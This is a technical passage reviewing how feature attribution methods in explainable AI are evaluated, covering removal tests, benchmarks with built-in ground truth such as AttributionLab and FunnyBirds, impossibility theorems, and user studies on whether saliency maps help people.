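Averaging treats all acceptable settings as equally good. *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI* (Hedström, Bommer and colleagues, 2023) instead tries to grade the metrics, and proposes using the grades to choose settings too. Like the comparison of randomisation tests described earlier, its framework, MetaQuantus, checks that scores are stable after small changes to the image or the network and fall after changes large enough to alter the predicted class. It also checks that small changes don't alter the ranking of the methods. It combines four measures of this behaviour into a grade between 0 and 1.

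On ImageNet, a removal test called pixel flipping scored 0.698. Faithfulness correlation, which compares the total attribution of random groups of pixels with the effect of changing them, scored 0.480. The difference was clearest in the rankings. After small changes, about 71% of the methods' positions stayed the same under pixel flipping, compared with about a third under faithfulness correlation. Because there were only three methods, shuffling them at random would also leave a third of the positions unchanged on average.

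MetaQuantus tests only reliability, so a worthless metric could get a high grade. Suppose a metric took the model's confidence in its original prediction and added a fixed bonus for each attribution method, without using the maps. Small changes would barely affect the scores and leave the ranking the same, while disruptive changes would lower the scores.

*Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks* (Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff, 2024) focuses on what replaces the removed pixels. In one comparison, which removed the highest-ranked regions first, integrated gradients ranked first of three methods when patches from random training images filled the gaps, and last when a diffusion model filled them. Removing the lowest-ranked regions first swapped the two results.

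To compare replacements, they removed image regions at random and measured how much confidence the model kept in its original class. They treated high remaining confidence as a sign that the model could still interpret the altered images. This score varied most with the replacement (0.188), less with the number of regions (0.074) and the model (0.055), and least with the shape of the regions (0.037). Training mattered as well as architecture. One version of ResNet-50 stayed confident when uniform patches covered much of an image, but a version trained differently did not.

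The same random-removal curve helps to explain why the two orders of removal disagree. If a replacement destroys the model's confidence whichever regions go first, a method has little room to show that its top regions matter more than random ones, but plenty of room to show that its bottom regions matter less. A gentle replacement has the opposite effect. Blücher and colleagues therefore combined both orders in one score, the symmetric relevance gain. If $A_{\text{low}}$, $A_{\text{high}}$ and $A_{\text{rand}}$ are the areas under the curves for lowest-first, highest-first and random removal, the gain is

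$$A_{\text{low}}-A_{\text{high}}=(A_{\text{low}}-A_{\text{rand}})+(A_{\text{rand}}-A_{\text{high}})$$

Subtracting one area from the other cancels out the random curve and much of the effect of the replacement. Blücher and colleagues report consistent rankings across 40 ways of removing regions, which leaves an evaluator much less room to pick a favourable setting than a highest-first test alone. But consistent rankings can still be wrong. If a test favours smooth maps in both orders, as ROAD may, the subtraction does not remove that bias.

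### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

*Back to the Baseline* (2025) argues, from examples and theory, that deletion and insertion rankings are highly sensitive to the replacement. The breast MRI study by Poolpol and colleagues gives a sense of how much this matters in practice. They scored the same maps with four ways of removing patches. One used a value far below the scans' normal range ("black"), one used a value far above it ("white"), and one used the lowest value in each scan. The fourth, attention masking, dropped the patches from the transformer's attention computation. These are some of the deletion scores, where lower is better:

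| Map | Black | White | Lowest value in scan | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |

With black patches, all three methods scored about the same as a random map, and HiResCAM scored slightly worse. With attention masking, all three clearly beat the random map. A study that used only black patches could have concluded that none of these methods produced useful maps.

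Poolpol and colleagues conclude that the ranking depends strongly on the replacement. However, Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout took the top two places with every replacement, and their confidence intervals overlapped. They also swapped places when the test covered only the first 30% of removals, again with overlapping intervals. The study covers 116 test scans and one classifier, which was right 57% of the time.

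Whether the maps were class-specific had a larger effect. Some methods explain a particular class, while attention maps are the same for every class. To make the comparison more even, Poolpol and colleagues averaged each class-specific method's maps over all classes. Grad-CAM's deletion score then worsened from 0.336 to 0.475, which is worse than a simple attention map's 0.407. Much of Grad-CAM's original advantage therefore came from being class-specific.

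*DECAF* (Lei You, 2026) examines the source of this dependence on settings. Its test takes two photographs of the same object against different backgrounds, reveals both gradually from a shared blurred image, and tracks the difference in the model's confidence. If the model's confidence clearly differs between the complete photographs, any earlier difference in the same direction counts as evidence and any in the opposite direction counts as contradiction. If its confidence is nearly the same for both, all earlier differences count as fragility. Evidence, contradiction, and fragility add up to the total response.

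You's study compared revealing the whole picture gradually with revealing it patch by patch. Revealing it by patches increased both the total response and contradiction by a factor of about 1.8. Evidence hardly changed, while fragility grew more than fourfold. When 72 models were ranked by total response, the correlation between the two methods' rankings was only 0.17 for one set of backgrounds and 0.26 for another. When they were ranked by evidence alone, the correlations were 0.86 and 0.77.

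These rankings are of models, so they don't directly show that attribution methods would rank more consistently. Evidence also has a built-in advantage because its direction depends on the complete photographs, which are the same in both tests. But the result suggests that much of the variation between settings comes from partial images on which the model's output has little to do with its final answer.

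### Deliberate selection and honest variation

Wickstrøm and colleagues showed that an evaluator could choose settings to favour a method. Neither they nor the other studies of settings described above showed that anyone had done this in a published comparison, but some of the conditions that would allow it are common. Blücher and colleagues note that papers often use pixel flipping to show that a new method is superior, and usually report only one combination of settings. Tomsett and colleagues found that researchers had mostly not explained their choice of replacement.

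When a paper reports one set of scores and doesn't explain its settings, readers can't tell whether the researchers chose them honestly or searched for ones that favored their method. Researchers may also try a few settings and keep one that gives sensible-looking results, without intending to mislead anyone. Rerunning published comparisons under other common settings could help detect bias. If the settings were chosen independently of the results, new methods should rise in the rankings about as often as they fall. If new methods mostly fall, the researchers probably let the results influence their choice of settings, though not necessarily on purpose.

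Better reporting would help with both problems. Sarpong and Commey offer authors and reviewers a ten-item checklist for attribution studies. It covers the model and output being explained, the method's baseline and random seeds, the result of a randomisation test, and at least one measure each of faithfulness and stability. However, the faithfulness item leaves out the test's settings. One of their sample answers gives an insertion score of 0.74 without the step size or starting canvas. Authors could therefore try 18 combinations of settings, report only the best result, and still satisfy all ten items.

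Another item could cover which settings the authors tried and why they chose the ones they report. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026), which optimises insertion and deletion directly, already does part of this. It reports results for two replacements because earlier work had found the scores sensitive to such choices, and it measures how the scores change with others. Wickstrøm and colleagues also propose an open database of benchmark results, where readers could compare a method's scores across settings that its developers did not choose.

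## Benchmarks in which the right answer is built in

Better reporting makes removal scores easier to compare, but it does not let anyone check them against the right answer. In other benchmarks, the tester builds in the right answer by altering real data so that an accurate model has to use a known feature, setting a model's weights by hand, or rendering artificial scenes in which a part can be removed without leaving a hole.

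### A signal the model has to use

Zhou and colleagues altered real datasets in two steps. They first weakened the link between the original features and the labels. In a task with two labels, each example keeps its label with probability $r$ and otherwise gets the other one, so a model that uses only the original features can expect an accuracy of at most $\max(r,1-r)$. They then added a signal that depends on the new label, such as a watermark on every image of one class. If $r=0.5$, the original photograph gives no information about the new label, so a model with 95% accuracy must be using the watermark.

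Their score is the share of the total attribution $s$ that falls in the region $F$ where the signal can appear:

$$\mathrm{Attr\%}(F)=\frac{\sum_{i\in F}|s_i|}{\sum_{i}|s_i|}$$

For an accurate model at $r=0.5$, this should be close to 100%. The region has to include every place where a signal for any class can appear. If one class has a mark at the top and the other at the bottom, a model may look only at the top and treat a missing mark there as evidence for the second class.

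The image test used photographs of bird species that are easy to confuse. Zhou and colleagues trained 100 networks, each on one pair of species with one of five signals: a watermark, a blurred edge, a darkened centre, a stripe of shifted colour or a stripe of noise. They then applied the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP to the roughly 70 networks that exceeded 95% accuracy. None of the methods consistently placed close to 100% of its attribution in the altered regions. SHAP did best, with an average of 69% in regions that covered 40% of the image. A random map would score 40%, so SHAP was about halfway between random and perfect.

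The results also depended on the signal. Methods often found a watermark when it was present but did worse on images where its absence was the evidence. SHAP's attribution to watermarks rose steadily as a network became more accurate during training, but for most other combinations of method and signal the trend was weak or noisy.

Part of the shortfall may reflect how the model works. High accuracy constrains the class the model predicts, but attribution methods explain a score, which plumage could still shift slightly without changing the class. This effect seems unlikely to account for 31% of SHAP's attribution.

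Unlike earlier designs, this one relabels the images, which is needed to show that a model uses a planted feature and not only that it could. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), Adebayo and colleagues placed dogs on one kind of background and birds on another. Their model was very accurate on backgrounds alone, and they concluded that a correct attribution should highlight only the background. Zhou and colleagues trained a model on the same dataset and found that it was accurate on the animals alone, on the backgrounds alone and on both together, so a map that highlights the dog could be right. Cutting out the dog doesn't settle which of the two the model uses, because the hole has the shape of a dog.

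The same method works for text. Zhou and colleagues gave beer reviews random labels, then changed every "a", "an" and "the" to "the" in reviews labelled positive and to "a" in those labelled negative. Because the labels were random, the classifier must have used the articles to reach its accuracy of more than 97%. Many researchers had used attention weights as explanations, yet articles received only 8.6% of this classifier's total attention weight, close to their 7.9% share of the words. The classifier was a recurrent network that mixes information from neighbouring words before it applies attention, so a weight on "beer" may partly reflect the "the" before it, but a person reading the weights would still not learn that the articles mattered.

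Rationale models, which select some words and classify the text from those alone, did much better and selected almost nothing but articles. In a harder version, only the articles in one half of each review matched the label. Here some models, especially those trained with reinforcement learning, missed useful articles and selected useless ones.

### A network with weights set by hand

A network trained on data with a known labelling rule may not learn that rule. In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) trained a network on images whose labels depended on objects at both the centre and the edge. The network reached 100% accuracy using only the objects at the edge. The researchers therefore designed the network as well as the data.

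Their main task is to name the colour that covers the most pixels among several coloured patches on a plain background. The network's first layers detect exact colours. For a whole number $x$, the following function outputs 1 if $x=N$ and 0 otherwise:

$$I_N(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(I_{>N-1}(x)-I_{>N}(x)\big),\qquad I_{>i}(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x-i)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x-i-1)\big)$$

An orange pixel has the values 255 for red, 127 for green and 0 for blue. The orange detector adds the three matching functions and subtracts 2, so it outputs 1 if all three values match and 0 if only two do. Later layers count the detected pixels of each colour. One version of the network has 17 layers and 675,033 weights. Every patch pixel affects the result equally. Pixels of the target colour count for it, pixels of the other patch colours count against it, and background pixels have no effect.

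Zhang and colleagues scored attributions by F1, which combines precision (how much of the attribution falls on relevant pixels) with recall (how much of the relevant area it covers). A method failed if it scored below 0.5. The failures had identifiable causes:

- DeepSHAP, a version of SHAP for neural networks, found the relevant pixels but often got their signs wrong. It passed when the testers ignored signs and failed when they scored positive or negative evidence separately.
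- LIME depended on the program that divided the image into regions. It failed with one such program and passed with two others.
- Integrated gradients and occlusion, which covers part of the image and records the change in output, failed with a black baseline and passed when the baseline was the true background colour, a very dark grey.

Grad-CAM passed as a detector of positive evidence, but Zhang and colleagues had blurred the right answer to allow for its coarse maps.

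Researchers can also use a network with known weights to check the removal tests themselves. Zhang and colleagues ranked the attribution methods by F1 and by three such tests, then correlated the rankings. One of the three, Sensitivity-N, compares the summed attribution of sets of pixels with the effect of removing them. Unfamiliar colours disturb the count in one version of the network, to imitate how trained networks behave on out-of-distribution inputs, and have no effect in the other.

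| Removal test | Correlation, unfamiliar colours disturb the count | Correlation, unfamiliar colours have no effect |
|---|---|---|
| Insertion | 0.02 | 0.42 |
| Deletion | 0.47 | 0.61 |
| Sensitivity-N | 0.65 | 0.81 |

This is direct evidence that out-of-distribution inputs can distort a ranking, although the size of the effect depends on how erratic the designers made the network. The second column shows that out-of-distribution inputs are not the only problem. Some of the remaining disagreement may come from F1, which penalises blurred maps even if they order the pixels sensibly.

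### Birds with removable parts

*FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) compromises by using a trained network in an artificial world. Its birds are assembled from 4 beaks, 3 pairs of eyes, 4 pairs of feet, 9 tails and 6 pairs of wings. These parts allow 2,592 combinations, 50 of which were made into species. A program renders each bird from varying angles among random background objects. It can also render the same scene without the beak, which leaves no grey patch.

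Half of the 50,000 training images went through a step that randomly removes up to five parts. If several species fit the parts that remain, all of them count as correct labels. A bird without a beak is therefore a familiar input. To measure how much each part matters, the tester removes it and records the fall in the network's score for the species. The correctness score compares these falls with the attribution that each part received:

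$$\text{Correctness}=\tfrac12+\tfrac12\,\rho$$

Here $\rho$ is the rank correlation over the five parts, averaged over 500 test images, so 0.5 means no relation. These are some of the results for three networks:

| Method | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| RISE | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.79 |
| Gradient × input | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.51 |

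A different method comes first on each network, so the ranking on one network does little to predict the ranking on another. Hesse and colleagues found that methods were generally weak on correctness, even those that identified the important parts well.

The "right answer" here still comes from removing parts. Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that removing them one at a time treats them as if the network handled each one separately, so redundant parts remain a problem.

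The same group later adapted the idea to real photographs. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2024), in *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models*, divided each ImageNet photograph into 16 patches and fine-tuned the network on a mixture of whole images and images with one random patch blanked out. The test removes one patch at a time in the same proportions, so the network has trained on exactly this kind of input. Because the choice of patch is random, it cannot reveal the class. All methods explain the same network, unlike in ROAR. The score is the rank correlation between each patch's attribution and the fall in the class score when that patch is missing. For ResNet-50, fine-tuning changed the winner:

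| Method | Ordinary network | Fine-tuned network |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.342 | 0.236 |
| Integrated gradients, random-noise baseline | 0.261 | 0.255 |
| Integrated gradients, black baseline | 0.208 | 0.196 |
| RISE | 0.192 | 0.131 |
| Plain gradient | 0.183 | 0.127 |

The benchmark is much less sensitive to the evaluator's settings than most. Rankings with a plain fill correlated at 0.99 with those from random fills and at 0.96 with those from blurred fills. The fine-tuned network is still slightly different from the original, although its accuracy on whole photographs rose only slightly, from 76.1% to 76.9%, and its confidence stayed much closer to the original's than another architecture's did.

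BagNet, a network that classifies small patches and adds up the results, scored 0.797 with its built-in explanations. Hesse and colleagues conclude that such models have more correct attributions. BagNet also has an advantage on this score because deleting one patch removes little besides that patch's contribution to the sum. In a network that combines distant patches, a faithful explanation may not match the effects of single deletions. An attribution method could also delete each of the 16 patches in turn and report how much the output falls, which would earn a perfect score of 1. Its report would describe single deletions accurately but omit how the patches work together.

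### A feature that is useful but unrelated to the label

Some benchmarks take the right answer from the data and not from the model, and the two can differ even if the model is perfect. Suppose a clinic screens for fever with a skin sensor that also reads higher in a warm room. Let $y$ be 1 for a patient with a fever and −1 for one without, and let $d$ be the effect of the room, which follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The model receives the skin reading and a room thermometer's reading:

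$$x_1=y+d,\qquad x_2=d,\qquad f(x)=x_1-x_2=y$$

The room's temperature, $x_2$, is unrelated to whether the patient is ill, so a model that used only $x_2$ would have to guess. The skin reading alone gives the right answer 84% of the time. A model that uses both is always right, because it subtracts the room's effect from the skin reading. Statisticians call a variable like $x_2$ a suppressor.

A healthy patient in a hot room, with $d=2$, has a skin reading of 1 and a room reading of 2, and the model outputs −1, meaning no fever. Gradient × input assigns 1 to the skin reading and −2 to the room reading. If the tester replaces the room reading with its average of 0, the output changes to 1, which wrongly indicates a fever. The model therefore relied on the room reading, and an attribution that marks it is faithful to the model. But anyone who concluded from the attribution that hot rooms prevent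 fever would be wrong about the data.

*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) counts a feature as important only if it has a statistical association with the label, so any attribution to the room is an error. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) built a benchmark on a definition of this kind and found that many popular methods did poorly. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) points out that gradient methods, LRP and deep Taylor decomposition all reduce to the model's weights when the model is linear. In the fever model these weights are 1 and −1, so all of these methods attribute importance to the suppressor. The benchmark is a sound warning to scientists who want to learn about a disease from a model's explanations, but as a test of faithfulness it would penalise these methods for correctly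 showing that the model uses the suppressor.

Shapley values involve a similar choice. In *Synthetic Benchmarks for Scientific Research in Explainable Machine Learning*, Liu, Khandagale and colleagues (2021) distinguish interventional values, which fill in missing features independently of the visible ones, from observational values, which use replacements that fit the visible ones. They recommend interventional values for explaining why a model refused a loan, and observational values for studying causes in biological data. Observational values can give credit to features the model never uses.

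For the healthy patient, the interventional values are 1 for the skin reading and −2 for the room reading, while the observational values are about −0.12 and −0.88. Even the observational values, which are meant to describe the data, give the room reading most of the credit, because the skin reading alone suggested a fever and the room reading ruled it out.

Liu and colleagues generated tables of data from known distributions so that they could compare attributions with exact Shapley values. In one test with correlated features, SHAPR, a version of SHAP designed for such data, had a correlation of 0.930 with the exact values. The correlation was 0.810 for SHAP, 0.711 for LIME and −0.127 for a method called breakDown, which was lower than the 0.004 for random weights. But breakDown came first on monotonicity, a score that checks whether the effects of features follow their ranking as the tester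 adds them one by one. It scored 0.562, against 0.525 for random weights and 0.517 for LIME. Liu and colleagues explain that breakDown picks features greedily by their effect on the output, which suits that score. The margin was small, but it shows that a method can win a test that resembles its own procedure even when its attributions don't match the exact values. SHAPR's high correlation likewise shows only that it estimates Shapley values well.

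*AGOP-IxG* (2026) also takes its right answers from the function that generated the data. Its networks classified about 921, 851 and 840 of 1,000 test rows correctly on three datasets, so they had not learned the function exactly. The benchmark scores only the correctly classified rows, but even on those a network can use the features slightly differently from the function, and a faithful explanation would then lose points. In each dataset, 14 or 15 of the 20 features are noise. The paper's own method filters attributions using gradients from across the dataset, which probably suits data where the same few features always matter.

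### Exploiting a built-in answer

A developer who knows what kind of signal a benchmark plants can tune a method to find it. In a backdoor test, for example, the tester trains a model to output a chosen class whenever a trigger, such as a small pattern in the corner, appears in an image, and then checks whether the attribution highlights the trigger. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) compared four kinds of backdoor. In two, including the classic BadNet, the trigger alone was enough to produce the decision, while in the other two its effect depended on the rest of the image. Most backdoor tests of attribution use variants of BadNet, so they do not cover features that work only in context. A method tuned on them could miss a suppressor like the room temperature.

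A method may also be able to find the planted feature without using the model. In AttributionLab, the relevant pixels are exactly the ones that differ from the background colour. A program that marks every such pixel would get a perfect F1 when signs don't count, whatever the network computes. Integrated gradients gets some of the same help from the true baseline, which gives every background pixel a score of 0.

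FunnyBirds is harder to exploit, but a lookup table of species could still score well. For any species the user asks about, the table would equally highlight whichever of the bird's parts belong to that species. Besides correctness, FunnyBirds scores completeness (whether the explanation includes the parts that matter and leaves out those that don't) and contrastivity (whether it changes suitably with the species). Suppose a scene has ten irrelevant background objects, and two of the bird's five parts don't matter to the network. The table would score about 0.91 for completeness, 1 for contrastivity and, if tied ranks count as no correlation, 0.5 for correctness. The average is 0.80, close to the 0.81 to 0.85 that integrated gradients achieved, although the table uses no information from the network. Only the correctness score would reveal the problem. Hesse and colleagues themselves doubt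 that a single score is enough, and their published comparison of 24 combinations includes no control of this kind.

Several 2026 benchmarks are open to the same objection. *xaitimesynth* (Baer, 2026) is software that adds a distinctive pattern to a known stretch of a time series and scores attributions by how well they locate it. Domeniconi and colleagues placed circles, squares and triangles on crowded pictures from *Where's Waldo?* and took the whole shape as the right answer. They reasonably argue that the background cannot predict the class, but a network might recognise a square from one corner. A shape detector would then score better than an attribution map that faithfully highlighted only that corner.

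One remedy is to keep the inputs fixed and change which signal matters. The beer reviews with articles in both halves come close to this. A program that marked every article would have a precision of about 50%, because half of the articles are irrelevant. If the tester also trains a second model for which the other half matters, no fixed rule for marking articles can be right for both. Such pairs are easy to construct with hand-built models, which *XAI-Units* (2025) combines with synthetic data in a collection of small tests. *FunnyNodules* (Gallée, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) offers artificial medical images with adjustable attributes, which could serve the same purpose if testers varied the labelling rule.

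Success on a toy model may also not carry over to a real one. Jumelet and Zuidema (2023), in *Feature Interactions Reveal Linguistic Structure in Language Models*, studied methods that score how strongly pairs of words or symbols act together. They trained small networks to recognise correctly nested brackets until accuracy was 100%, so a good method should link each bracket to its partner. They then tried the methods on a RoBERTa model fine-tuned to judge whether English sentences are acceptable, and checked whether the methods linked each word to its grammatical parent. A perfect score is 1, and chance is about 0.5.

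| Method and replacement for missing symbols | Brackets | English sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Group ablation, zeros | 0.684 | 0.702 |
| Group ablation, sampled symbols | 0.938 | 0.491 |
| Shapley interaction index, zeros | 0.555 | 0.746 |
| Shapley interaction index, sampled symbols | 0.923 | 0.696 |

Sampled replacements did far better on the toy bracket task but worse on English. By this measure, a developer who chose settings on the toy task would have chosen the wrong ones for RoBERTa. Jumelet and Zuidema note that RoBERTa may instead rely less on grammatical structure than they expected. The experiment cannot decide between these explanations because nobody knows the right answer for RoBERTa.

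### Why failure on an easy case still counts

Defenders of these benchmarks accept that the tests are unrealistic. Hesse and colleagues compare theirs to a controlled laboratory experiment, and argue that it remains useful as long as methods do poorly at explaining even the models trained on it. Zhang and colleagues argue that if a method is supposed to be faithful for every model of a certain type, failing on one such model refutes the claim, although no number of passes can prove it.

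The argument is strong if the right answer is certain and the test model is an easier case for the method. Zhou and colleagues' test with relabelled images largely meets both conditions, since its networks have a standard architecture and learned in the usual way. AttributionLab's right answer is more certain, but its model is stranger. Its orange detector switches off completely if the green value changes from 127 to 128, a difference that nobody would notice and that a trained network would normally ignore. Such a network is easy for people to understand, but it may be harder for a gradient-based method to explain than an ordinary one. The baseline failures are more convincing, because Zhang and colleagues also found that integrated gradients highlighted different objects in photographs when they changed the baseline.

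Zhou and colleagues recommend a dry run before relying on a method. A hospital worried that its model uses timestamps could relabel some of its own X-rays, add timestamps that match the new labels, train the same kind of network and see whether the method highlights them. If it doesn't, the hospital has no reason to trust a map from its real model that leaves timestamps unhighlighted. Passing the test would tell the hospital only about timestamps, not about artefacts it hasn't thought of.

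## Whether faithful explanations help people

Even when the map from the hospital's model highlights the timestamp, the hospital benefits only if someone looks at the map, works out what the model is doing and acts on it. Faithfulness benchmarks don't test any of those steps, so some researchers have run studies with people.

The studies ask participants to judge whether the explanation looks right, to predict the model's output, or to make a decision with the model's help. The first task measures plausibility, while the other two measure usefulness for different purposes. For example, someone may be able to predict a dog classifier's output without knowing which breed is in the photograph.

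Many evaluations measure only how explanations look to people. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), 65 graduate students rated whether gradient maps gave enough information to understand a model's decision, and whether they trusted its classification. Neither these students nor the radiologists who ranked REAL-X's selections had to predict anything.

### Ratings and predictions

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, collected both ratings and predictions from 32 undergraduates who had all taken a course in computer science or statistics. The models either classified film reviews or used a table of personal details to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year.

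In one test, participants studied 16 examples with the model's outputs and predicted its outputs for new inputs. They then saw the same 16 examples with explanations and made the same predictions again. In the other test, they saw an input with the model's output and predicted its output for an edited version of that input, first without and then with an explanation of the original output. The model was wrong on half of the inputs, so participants could not succeed just by giving the right answer.

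LIME raised accuracy by 11.3 percentage points (margin of error 8.8) on the income data but by only 1.0 on film reviews. The only other clear gain, 9.5 points on edited inputs, came from a method that shows the most similar known example. Hase and Bansal made 20 such comparisons, and chance alone would produce about one significant result among them. The margins of error were also too wide to rule out moderate benefits from the other methods.

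Participants also rated from 1 to 7 how well each explanation showed why the system produced its output. A combination of four methods got some of the best ratings but did not clearly improve accuracy. On film reviews, each extra rating point was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 points. Ratings may therefore be a very poor guide to whether an explanation helps.

### When saliency maps help people predict a classifier

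Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, recruited 1,150 people online for a larger test with images. Participants saw five images with the classifier's outputs and, in most groups, saliency maps. They then predicted its outputs for seven new images without maps. They repeated this twice with new examples. About 30 people per group passed the quality checks.

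The three tasks represented different uses of explanations. One classifier distinguished huskies from wolves partly by the background, so the maps could reveal this bias. Another classified leaves from two families that most people can't tell apart. The third often confused two kinds of fox from ImageNet, and participants had to learn when it would fail.

The utility score divides the accuracy of people who trained with maps by that of people who trained without them, combined over the three sessions. A control group saw maps of what naturally stands out in an image, which do not depend on the classifier.

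| Map | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| Plain gradient | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Gradient × input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Control | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

Maps clearly helped with the biased classifier. In the last session, people who had trained with Grad-CAM were right 84.1% of the time, compared with 62.9% for those without maps. Gains on leaves were smaller, and no method helped with foxes. The best method also changed with the task. The plain gradient was among the least useful methods for huskies but among the most useful for leaves.

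Colin and colleagues then compared utility with deletion scores. The relationship was weak and possibly negative, and some of the methods with the best deletion scores were the least useful. Deletion scores also did not predict that the maps would fail on foxes.

### Why a faithful map can be useless

To explain the fox result, Colin and colleagues favour the view that a saliency map shows where the classifier found its evidence but not what the evidence was. A map may correctly highlight an ear without revealing whether the classifier responded to its shape, colour or size, so when two foxes look similar, the same highlighted ear could support either answer. Location is enough when the background indicates the answer, because anyone can see that the highlighted area is snow.

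They tested this by measuring how similar the highlighted regions of the two classes looked. Utility was lower when the regions were more similar, and the fox regions were very similar under every method. This fits the explanation, but the study had only three tasks, which also differed in other ways. Fel later pursued the idea with CRAFT, a method that extracts the visual concepts a network uses and estimates how important each one is.

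A faithful explanation can also be too complex to use. A complete list of a network's weights leaves nothing out, but nobody could predict the next output from it. Colin and colleagues estimated each map's complexity by how well it compressed as a JPEG file. For huskies and wolves, the simplest maps were the most useful. The results for leaves were inconclusive, and complexity did not explain the failure on foxes.

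People also need different information for different tasks, so an explanation that suits one person could serve another badly. Subhash and colleagues compare a loan applicant with a scientist studying a model of protein interactions. The applicant needs a short list on which every item would change the outcome. The scientist doesn't want to miss a real lead, but may accept a longer list with some false ones, since expertise can weed them out.

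### The impossibility theorems

An attribution can even be correct by its own definition and still not tell the applicant what to do. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved this for methods that are complete and linear, which include SHAP and integrated gradients. A complete method's scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over a baseline distribution $\mu$:

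$$\sum_j \Phi_j = f(x)-\mathbb{E}_{X\sim\mu}\,f(X)$$

If the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, a linear method also gives each feature the score it would get if its function were the whole model.

Suppose a lender's model scores applicants only by how much they already owe. An applicant who owes £4,000 scores 0.6, and the baseline of no debt scores 0.2. Any complete method must give the debt an attribution of 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4. In one model, the score rises steadily with debt. In another, it peaks at 0.7 for a debt of £2,000 and then falls. Paying off £1,000 would hurt the applicant under the first model and help under the second, but the attribution is 0.4 in both cases.

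The theorem extends this to many features and to any two patterns of behaviour near the input. Suppose a user wants to test the claim that raising a feature raises the output. Specificity is the chance of accepting the claim when it is true, and sensitivity is the chance of rejecting it when it is false, each for the least favourable model. For a user who sees only a complete and linear attribution,

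$$\text{specificity}\le 1-\text{sensitivity}$$

A coin toss achieves equality, with 0.5 for both. The proof constructs models that behave in any chosen way near the input, then changes their behaviour farther away until their attributions match. It therefore requires a class of models flexible enough to allow these changes, which neural networks easily are, and a baseline that extends beyond the neighbourhood of the input.

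This is a worst-case result, so SHAP could still work well on the networks people actually train. Bilodeau and colleagues checked this on eight datasets, with ten networks for each. They used each method to predict whether raising a feature would increase the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost every case. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did much better than guessing on images.

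The image result is less worrying than the results for tables, because the test changed one pixel at a time and few people use a saliency map to learn about a single pixel. People do use SHAP to predict what would happen if a feature changed. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend changing the feature and running the model again. But in their example with ten features, it takes about 20,000 runs to detect sensitivity to small changes more than 90% of the time with no false alarms.

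*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no feature ranking can be faithful, stable and complete at once when features are collinear.

### Deciding whether to trust a prediction

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, asked whether maps help people make decisions. Their 320 participants saw a photograph, a classifier's label and its confidence, and decided whether the label was right. Some also saw a Grad-CAM map or a map from Extremal Perturbation, which searches for the pixels that best support the label. Others saw the three most similar training images from the predicted class. A control group saw maps from a program that finds the most prominent object and ignores the classifier. These are the average accuracies, in per cent:

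| Shown with the label and confidence | ImageNet | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 72.4 | 61.7 |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6 | 60.6 |
| Extremal Perturbation | 73.9 | 56.7 |
| Most prominent object (control) | 72.1 | 61.7 |
| Three similar training images | 76.1 | 57.2 |

The differences between the three kinds of map on ImageNet were not statistically significant. For dog breeds, Extremal Perturbation and the similar images made people significantly less accurate. The test set was unusual because the label was wrong for two thirds of the images, and half of those had been altered to fool the classifier. Someone who rejected every label would have scored about 67%, higher than any group scored on dogs.

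Results were better when Nguyen and colleagues left out the altered images and weighted the rest to match ordinary ImageNet photographs. Using a confidence threshold alone to accept labels was right 80.8% of the time. People who saw the confidence were right 84.8% of the time, and people who also saw maps reached up to 88.8%. But the control maps gave a similar improvement, so the benefit may have had little to do with what the maps showed about the classifier.

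Within each method, they also correlated people's accuracy on an image with three automatic scores for its map. The correlations ranged from −0.12 to 0.22. All three scores compare the map with a hand-drawn box around the object, so they don't test faithfulness, and the study doesn't show whether removal tests can predict good decisions. Baer and colleagues, in the 2026 study described below, nevertheless count the result as evidence about correctness metrics in general.

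Attribution maps and other explanations help with some decisions. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalysed an experiment in which people tried to spot deceptive texts, and all three types of explanation reliably improved their accuracy. But the survey *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) describes user-study results as often inconsistent, and reports that explanations of individual predictions were not significantly better than confidence scores alone.

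### How an unfaithful map can seem useful

An explanation can look useful in a prediction test because it reveals the answer. LIME's output includes a predicted probability, so a participant who sees it for a test input can read off the model's likely output. Hase and Bansal therefore tested participants on different inputs from the ones they explained, and Colin and colleagues removed the attribution maps during testing.

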